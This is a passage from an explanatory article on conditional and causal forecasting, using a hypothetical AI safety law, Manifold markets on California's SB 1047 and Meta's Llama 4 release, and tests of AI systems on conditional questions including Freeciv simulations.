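(4/76 × 40%) + (72/76 × 10%) ≈ 11.6%.

The law reduces the probability of harm from 16% to 12%, although it seems to almost double it. To find the actual effect, the forecaster has to compare a world in which the law always passes with one in which it never does, keeping the chance of an incident at 20% in both.

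The correct conditional forecast gets a better Brier score, even though it makes the law look bad. If the law passes, a forecaster who said 22.5% will average 0.174, while one who understands the law's effect perfectly but answers the conditional question with 12% will average 0.185. The bias can also make a useless law look helpful, if governments pass safety laws mainly where companies are already careful.

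Assigning the law at random, as in a trial of an AI tool, would remove the bias, but researchers would still learn very little from a single law. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious harm from 16% to 12% at the usual significance level, they would need about 1,200 places with the law and 1,200 without it. They would need fewer if they measured a more common outcome.

Conditional forecasts also can't be checked if the condition isn't met. Manifold's traders gave a 12% chance that, if SB 1047 became law, at least two AI organisations would move significant operations out of California because of it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could check this forecast.

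In an undated copy of Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, traders jointly forecast whether the bill would become law and whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model openly. They put 4% on the bill becoming law with an open release, 4% on it becoming law without one, 71% on it failing with an open release, and 21% on it failing without one. The implied chance of an open release was therefore 50% if the bill became law (4/8) and 77% if it failed (71/92). Meta released the model's weights in April 2025, which fits the 77% forecast but cannot show whether the law would have made a difference. The market had only 16 traders and put the chance of the bill becoming law at 8%, so few people had much reason to correct the 50% forecast.

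### Testing AI systems on conditional questions

Language models now rival top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but in an early test, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them. Alexander (2026) reports this test result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the test about a year earlier.

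The experts who spoke to Alexander expected AI systems to improve gradually. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months. The older result may already be out of date, because the systems have since improved a lot at ordinary forecasting.

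AI systems could have an advantage in separating cause from correlation. In the example above, a forecaster could remove the bias by comparing cases with the same incident history (30% with 40%, and 7.5% with 10%). Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI system. The result will still be biased if the forecaster leaves out an important factor. Some companies already sell something similar. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool when the condition is a choice they control. According to Alexander, at least one company tries to combine conditional forecasts in this way, but nobody has studied how well it works.

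To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see the range of outcomes with and without the change. The institute's paper on this work is probably *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which is about forecasts of simulated worlds.

Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in both, which is still a guess. A system that confuses cause with correlation in Freeciv will probably do the same with a real law. One that succeeds in the game could still fail on the law, because it would have to identify the relevant factors itself. Its forecast of the law's effect would also be hard to check, because nobody can replay the year without the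 law.
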